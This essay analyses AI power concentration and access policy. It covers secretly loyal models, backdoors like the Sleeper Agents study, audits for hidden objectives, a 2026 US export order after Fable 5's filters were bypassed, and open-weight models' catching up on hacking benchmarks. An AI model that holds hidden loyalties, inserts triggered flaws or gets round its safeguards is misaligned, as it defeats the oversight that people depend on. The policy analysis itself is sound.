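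Soldiers and police still do most of the physical work of seizing power, such as arresting people, which a language model can't do. But armies are buying more autonomous weapons, and some seizures of power involve little violence. For example, an elected leader can dismiss judges, rig elections and replace officials who object. AI could do some of those officials' work, such as running a tax office, but probably not yet, because current agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that AI researchers give them.

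People plotting a coup would also need exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, for planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. Competitors a few months behind could offer their own models to the people defending the government. That would be a real obstacle to a slow plan but much less of one to a fast plan, since a coup can be over in days. It would also be less of an obstacle if the plotter already runs the government, which may be able to restrict who else gets the strongest models.

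Then the AI systems must obey the conspirators. A leader might arrange this openly by ordering a military to use systems that answer only to that leader. Davidson and colleagues' more distinctive concern is secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to behave normally until it has a chance to help one person. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that something similar is technically possible. They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

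A developer's colleagues might notice such tampering, and investigators can find some hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had secretly trained to pursue a particular goal. Three teams discovered the goal. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, did not. A real conspirator would try harder to hide the goal than these researchers did, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will look at the training data.

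Finally, the state must come to rely on the disloyal systems before anyone finds out. Armed forces could buy from several suppliers and test what they buy, so that one company's hidden loyalty would not be in every system they use. This would protect them less if only two or three companies make good enough models. A disloyal model that helped to build its successor might also pass its loyalty on to it.

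There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, and a plan that needs all of these steps is unlikely to succeed. The case for precautions is that some take little effort now and would be hard to introduce later, when the people they restrain have more power to refuse.

### Assessors inside the company

Companies have begun to let outsiders look at their internal models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. In October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to its employees', and in November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations.

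The arrangement has already led to the correction of one public statement. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain and called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's figures. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR is evidently willing to criticise its host, since in May it had judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

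The public still has to take much of METR's verdict on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry and points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The redactions may still be justified, because a company's rivals, including foreign governments, would want to read about a method that doubles its speed.

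Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners, remove them, or decide what they tell the public. A government could give AI assessors similar independence by legally requiring developers to give them access and by letting them send the full evidence to a regulator in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a quicker version, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the complete report.

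METR was measuring the speed of research. Assessors looking for misuse would need different evidence, such as records of what each person, including the chief executive, had used an unreleased model for. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that assessors would also need to see the training data.

### Disclosure rules for internal models

Laws that apply when a company releases a model can miss one that it never releases. The European Union's AI Act, for example, mainly covers models that a company puts on the market and exempts research and testing before then. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, goes further by requiring the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a developer that found a more efficient method could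 build a stronger model below the limit.

OpenAI says that governments should require companies to track publicly how far AI has automated their research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Regular figures, calculated the same way by every company, would show whether one of them is pulling ahead, which OpenAI's figures alone can't show. Publishing them might also make the other companies hurry. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting the most sensitive figures privately and publishing them after a delay.

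Existing laws can force companies to disclose some information. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. A company that misleads investors risks penalties and lawsuits, so such a statement carries more weight than a blog post. But investors mostly need to know about profits, and private companies and government laboratories don't make these filings because they don't sell shares to the public.

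Any rule also has to cover more than the newest model. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power it used for Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59% in a week, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the decline. A company that must report on one restricted model could likewise shift much of its work to another.

### What competition law can reach

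American and European competition law allows a company to have the best product, or even a monopoly, if it got there by doing better work, but forbids certain ways of gaining or abusing that position. A developer that used its unreleased model to write superior accounting software would normally be acting lawfully, even if every competitor closed. Companies also generally don't have to share their inventions with rivals.

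The law is more useful against a supplier that exploits its customers' secrets. The European Commission investigated Amazon for using independent sellers' private data to help its own retail business compete with them, and in December 2022 Amazon made a binding promise to stop. A similar promise from AI developers would address the suspicion behind the Navier–Stokes dispute if someone could inspect their records. But enforcement against companies this large is slow. The Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010, and the final court ruling came in 2024.

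Authorities can sometimes make a dominant company share its technology. In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T settled a competition case by agreeing to license its existing patents, nearly all for free. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that other companies then built more on those inventions, except in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. Ordering a developer to share an AI model would be riskier than ordering a company to share transistor patents, because more people could then misuse the model.

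Competition law can also obstruct safety measures. If the leading companies agreed among themselves to slow down, as Pachocki hopes, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict competition. Governments would probably have to grant an exemption, and would then need to make sure the companies didn't use it to fix prices.

### Splitting control within the company

A company can make misuse harder by ensuring that no single person can direct its strongest model in secret. It could require staff from separate departments to approve changes to training, keep records of use that executives can't erase, and give a security team the right to report to the board. Davidson and colleagues also want internal models to refuse to help anyone seize power, even if the head of the company asks.

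An incident at Elon Musk's company xAI shows why approvals need technical enforcement. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. People noticed the change within hours because it was so clumsy, but they might never have noticed a subtle change to a model that only xAI's staff could use.

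Formal power within a company can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but the company couldn't operate without its staff. Employees could use the same threat to stop an executive who tried to misuse a model. That threat will weaken as AI does more of their work, so before that happens the company would need to give outside assessors or a regulator the power to suspend the model's use.

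## The American order that cut off two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to effectively suspend two AI models, although no American regulator has a general power to do so. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Until then it had mostly controlled the chips that models run on.

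### From launch to withdrawal

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Compliance Week reports that the order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber security agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give agencies up to 30 days with a new model before its release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters.

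Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of it. The two sides disagree about what happened next. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a person close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

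The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that evening. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including those who worked at Anthropic. Some of the people best able to fix the filters may therefore have lost access to the model they needed to test.

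On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that by 30 June the company had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

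By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, according to Lutnick, the company had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government agencies earlier access to its most advanced models, with staff and computing power to help test them. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

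### How serious was the bypass?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Anthropic says the technique only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same work. Every model the company tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

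If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra help. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its assessment has some outside support. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and described it as defensive research rather than a jailbreak (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The government has not published evidence for its more alarming account.

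The order was also a poor fit for the reported problem. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a user's nationality is a poor guide to the danger. A flaw in Fable 5's filters also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer filters and was available only to vetted partners. One possible explanation is a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source.

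### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company shows a controlled chip design to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, even though the design has not left the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

The Commerce Department usually publishes rules listing what needs a licence. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person in the world.

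Lawyers mainly dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The case would be clearer if Anthropic had sent someone the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. But customers send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, without ever receiving the weights.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

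The government has two possible replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one based on distillation, which is training a competing model on another model's answers. Because access makes distillation possible, it would give away some of the technology. But the export rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

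The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this could arguably cover an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The argument would not cover help with a spreadsheet, so it justifies requiring filters for dangerous answers much better than it justifies banning all foreign use.

The letter also cited unusual legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule meant to keep American products away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that those services might want a model this good at hacking, but says nobody had used such grounds to require licences for every foreigner in every country.

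Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the practical need for a ruling. If a future administration sends a similar letter, the company that receives it will face the same uncertainty and probably the same pressure to comply before challenging it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, does not settle the matter, because it controls physical chips shipped abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had put the weights of the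 most advanced closed models under export control but was never enforced.

### The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

Some observers suspected that the June order continued an older dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a military contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

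*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts a 24 February meeting where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, the department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

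The dispute was over who decides how a state may use a powerful tool, but Anthropic had less control than either side's rhetoric suggested. The two prohibitions existed only in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with Claude, so an official could have broken the terms without Anthropic noticing. A written prohibition might still have given a reluctant subordinate grounds to object.

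The courts have divided over the government's response. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and noted that officials now conceded Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate decision, made under a different law, to exclude Claude from the military's supply chain, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

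I think a hurried reaction, made worse by months of mistrust, explains the June order better than a planned punishment of Anthropic, but the officials' motives are not public. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which doesn't look like a campaign against one company. Other evidence fits punishment better. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also treated more strictly than OpenAI, since it received an order rather than a request.

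### Who lost access and who gained control

The order was meant to keep a dangerous ability from foreign adversaries, but defenders were among the first to lose access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the removal stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

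The immediate harm to defenders abroad was probably modest. The two models had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them. Anthropic also left its other models running, and any partner that still had Mythos Preview could have kept using it. Attackers lost little, since they could still rent other companies' models or run downloaded ones.

A longer ban would have done more damage, especially after 26 June, when American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5. A power company in Ohio could then have searched its software for flaws with a better tool than a power company in Denmark had, while both faced attackers whose tools kept improving. Over a year, that could have made the Danish company the easier target.

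The order shifted control over access from Anthropic to the government, at least for a time. In April Anthropic had decided by itself who would get Mythos Preview, but in June the list of approved users was an annex to Lutnick's letter. On the day of the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime for American models. This slightly overstates it, because the licence requirement lasted 18 days and the review framework of 2 June is formally voluntary. But a company that had seen a competitor lose its best product in an evening would find it hard to decline a review.

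One clear advantage of government control over Anthropic's is that American voters can remove the people who exercise it, though voters in other countries cannot. But the government also has its own uses for hacking tools. The NSA, which kept the flaw behind EternalBlue from Microsoft, is helping to design the review framework. Having an unreleased model for up to 30 days could give the NSA a head start over everyone the model might help to defend. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the reviews to an agency that does no spying and requiring it to report any flaws it finds to the software's makers.

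### Countries that rent their AI from abroad

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey use the June order as their central example. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's defence against hacking, and that a foreign government has now shown it can remove that access without notice. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. Every other country depends on them to some degree, and China could also withhold its companies' future models.

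They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, although most European governments had been American allies for decades. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly warned in June that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

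Building an equally good model is much harder than launching satellites, because the best models keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts of power, while one cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Heavy spending doesn't necessarily make a country independent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and had to accept limits on working with China.

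Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection. Important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model on computers in their own country as a fallback, and practise switching to it. A country could build enough computing capacity to run such models for its government and critical services at a cost of between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its diplomats should seek advance consultation, exemptions for allied defenders and published criteria for any future restriction. When the countries that produce the models suspend access, they should exempt allied security agencies and operators of vital services.

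The fallback seems more valuable than the diplomacy. The next administration may not keep a promise from Washington, and the GPS comparison suggests that even close allies don't fully believe such promises. Using two suppliers helps less than it seems to, because the US government can cut off both if they are American, and if one is Chinese, the organisation has to worry about Beijing as well.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the June order was not aimed at Europe, and that it reached foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems right, particularly since Americans lost access too. But a hospital that loses a security tool is equally exposed whether or not anyone meant to harm it. Woodward and Rogoyski also say that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

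Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski see merit in this argument, but reply that a control can fail slowly, and that a country cut off for months while models improve quickly would suffer in the meantime.

Their own evidence shows that most attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, which limits how urgent the problem is. They think a poorer country would almost certainly get more protection today from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model. Dependence on American models gives such a country a reason to buy a fallback over the next few years, but doesn't justify neglecting updates now.

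### What a fairer process could have done

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that governments should be able to block dangerous models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedies. One proportionate remedy in June would have been to tell Anthropic to send every request involving software flaws to a weaker model until the company had repaired the filter. That would have dealt with the reported bypass and left the rest of Fable 5 working for everyone.

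The voluntary review in the 2 June order might not have prevented the problem. Anthropic says it worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others before the launch, and that they tested Fable 5's filters for thousands of hours in total. Amazon's researchers found their bypass technique within three days of the release. Another 30 days of testing could have uncovered it, but some bypasses will always appear only after far more people use a model. A government therefore also needs a measured way to respond after release.

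The European Union has had something closer to this since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model within the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to state its legal basis and reasons when it asks for access, and developers can challenge its decisions in court.

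These powers came too late for the June case. If Amazon had found the bypass in September, the Commission could have tested Fable 5 itself and asked for a better filter while Europeans kept using the model. The Commission would probably have taken longer than the few hours the American government needed, and that delay would have mattered if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials claimed.

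European law could not have restored access, because the Commission cannot make an American company offer a useful model when the American government forbids it. The Commission can stop a company from offering a dangerous model in Europe, but its powers end at the EU's borders, so an attacker elsewhere could still use a recalled model against a European bank.

### Limits on how far one state can get ahead

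These powers all apply to models that already exist. Some proposals would instead limit the capability gap between states before anyone could exploit it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list guaranteeing a balance of power as one possible use of a new kind of AI chip. Each chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. For example, two rival states might agree to limit the computing power each uses to train a model, and each could check the other's compliance without seeing the model.

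Neither state would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own version, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed. An international body would follow chips from the factory to the data centre and take apart a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the body would have a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with 0.1% if only one device had been tampered with. The sampling would therefore be much better at exposing a large secret training project than at preventing the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

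Such chips could not have helped in June 2026, because they were still a proposal and existing data centres used ordinary ones. Even a complete system would not have shown whether the bypass of Fable 5 was dangerous, since that depended on the model's answers to users. A limit on computing power might also have missed Mythos Preview's lead, which Anthropic attributed to its researchers' ideas. And a processor that can stop a chip from working could become another way to cut a country off. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if one bloc made the processors for the other's chips, hidden flaws might let the first bloc restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

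China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests a simpler bargain in which the United States would offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. This would need no new chips and could reduce Chinese fears of an American monopoly on the best hacking tool. But China would be relying on a service that the American government had shown it could shut off in an evening. In November the United States instead placed new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

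## Whether to withhold a powerful model, share it with defenders or release it

Developers usually decide who gets a model, though governments can intervene, as the US government did in June 2026. Developers can limit a model to vetted users, give defenders a head start before a wider release, or publish the weights immediately. Withholding a model protects people only until attackers find a good enough substitute, so its value depends on how fast substitutes appear. This speed is best measured in hacking, because AISI and other testers have given the same tasks to successive models since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

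### How fast rivals matched Mythos Preview

Other developers of closed models, which run only on computers the developer controls, caught up within weeks on some tests but took months on others. On AISI's 32-step network attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview but did worse than the newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. Like the first Mythos Preview, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the control system, according to The Decoder.

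The security company XBOW ranked the two models differently. Johnson reports that GPT-5.5 achieved one of the best results XBOW had recorded for exploiting flaws, while Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws but less good at exploiting them. XBOW's tests include attacks on running websites, whereas ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview did well, covers one part of one browser.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack by 23 July, three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, at least matching the newer Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers did not get all of that ability, because the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

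Defenders have more reason to care about when open-weight models catch up than about when rival closed models do, because the developer of a closed model can still ban users who misuse it.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened its Kimi K3 model to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws and on the 32-step network attack.

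On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because ExploitBench gives credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the program or changing its memory. The previous best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%.

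Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six and seven times. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The first version of Mythos Preview had averaged about 22 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens, so in late July the best open-weight model was still behind the model Anthropic had announced in April.

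The closed models were tested with their safeguards off, so their results show the most they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not need to be turned off, because they did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

The network was also the same easy, undefended target that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, and its designers had built in a route for an attack. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. But a low success rate would not protect a network that an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. On a defended network, the failed attempts would give the owner many chances to notice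 the attack.

### Newer open-weight models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and gave it first to trusted partners (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). It also offered a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said Z.ai was, as far as they knew, the first Chinese developer to publicly justify delaying an open release on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as calling the move a sign of more sophisticated risk management.

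The delay was short, and the model was out by 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the British and American testers had also found that open-weight models' safeguards hindered them very little.

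Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Independent results for GLM-5.3 are more modest. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

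The evidence is stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old one, such as real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of these networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

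Open-weight models took no more than about seven months to match Mythos Preview at attacking networks, assuming Mythos 5 was at least as good as its predecessor. They may not have matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, where Kimi K3 had failed completely in July.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Test | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
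| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three better-defended networks | About 5 months | AISI |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December AISI thought the gap was broadly unchanged. The best closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest simulation, but two OpenAI models have done so, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

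An attacker may not need to wait for an equally good model. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed much worse, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. However, anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so most small criminals would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could still ban them.

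### Who finds a substitute first?

A delay of five to seven months could help or hurt defenders, depending on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of two groups that a developer has shut out: sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, and the many ordinary defenders, including volunteer maintainers and small organisations. Members of either group may get a substitute by developing their own model, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for another company's release. Adversaries may also steal the weights.

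Commey writes λS for the rate at which adversaries find an adequate substitute, and λD for the rate at which defenders do. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of having found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's main example, λS is 0.95 per year and λD is 0.70 per year, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones.

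The central result is that restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ, which makes the expected time with the capability λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This increases with λ, so the group with the higher λ gets more time. If ρ is 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a difference of about two months.

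In practice, λS might be higher because an intelligence agency can break into a developer's computers or set up false companies to buy access, while a volunteer who maintains a small program can do neither legally. But λS could also be lower if most defenders get protection from a large security company that already has the model, since they may then be faster than most adversaries.

Even when λS is higher, the result does not show that the developer should release the model. In the example, release after a year would raise adversaries' access from 61% to 100% and defenders' from 50% to 100%. Defenders would gain more than adversaries, but access for casual misusers, people with harmful aims who cannot find a substitute by themselves, could rise from almost nothing to 100%.

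The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Releasing it then adds slightly more to adversaries' expected capability (0.68) than to defenders' (0.61), even though most adversaries would soon have had a substitute anyway.

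### The chance that defenders finish in time

A developer that plans to release a model eventually can first give it to chosen defenders, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing with a model it never released to the public. The head start is worth something only if those defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the release. Commey gives the probability of this as

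μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy their protection and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the chance that a defender finishes before an adversary if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before it does.

Suppose λS is 0.95 a year and the window lasts half a year (τ = 0.5). For defenders who need three months on average (μ = 4), the fraction is 4/4.95, or 0.81, and the part in brackets is 0.92, so they succeed about 74% of the time. Those who need a year on average (μ = 1) succeed only about 32% of the time. The values of μ and τ are illustrative, as is Commey's value of λS.

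| Defenders' average time | 6-month window | 12-month window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 12 months | 32% | 44% | 51% |

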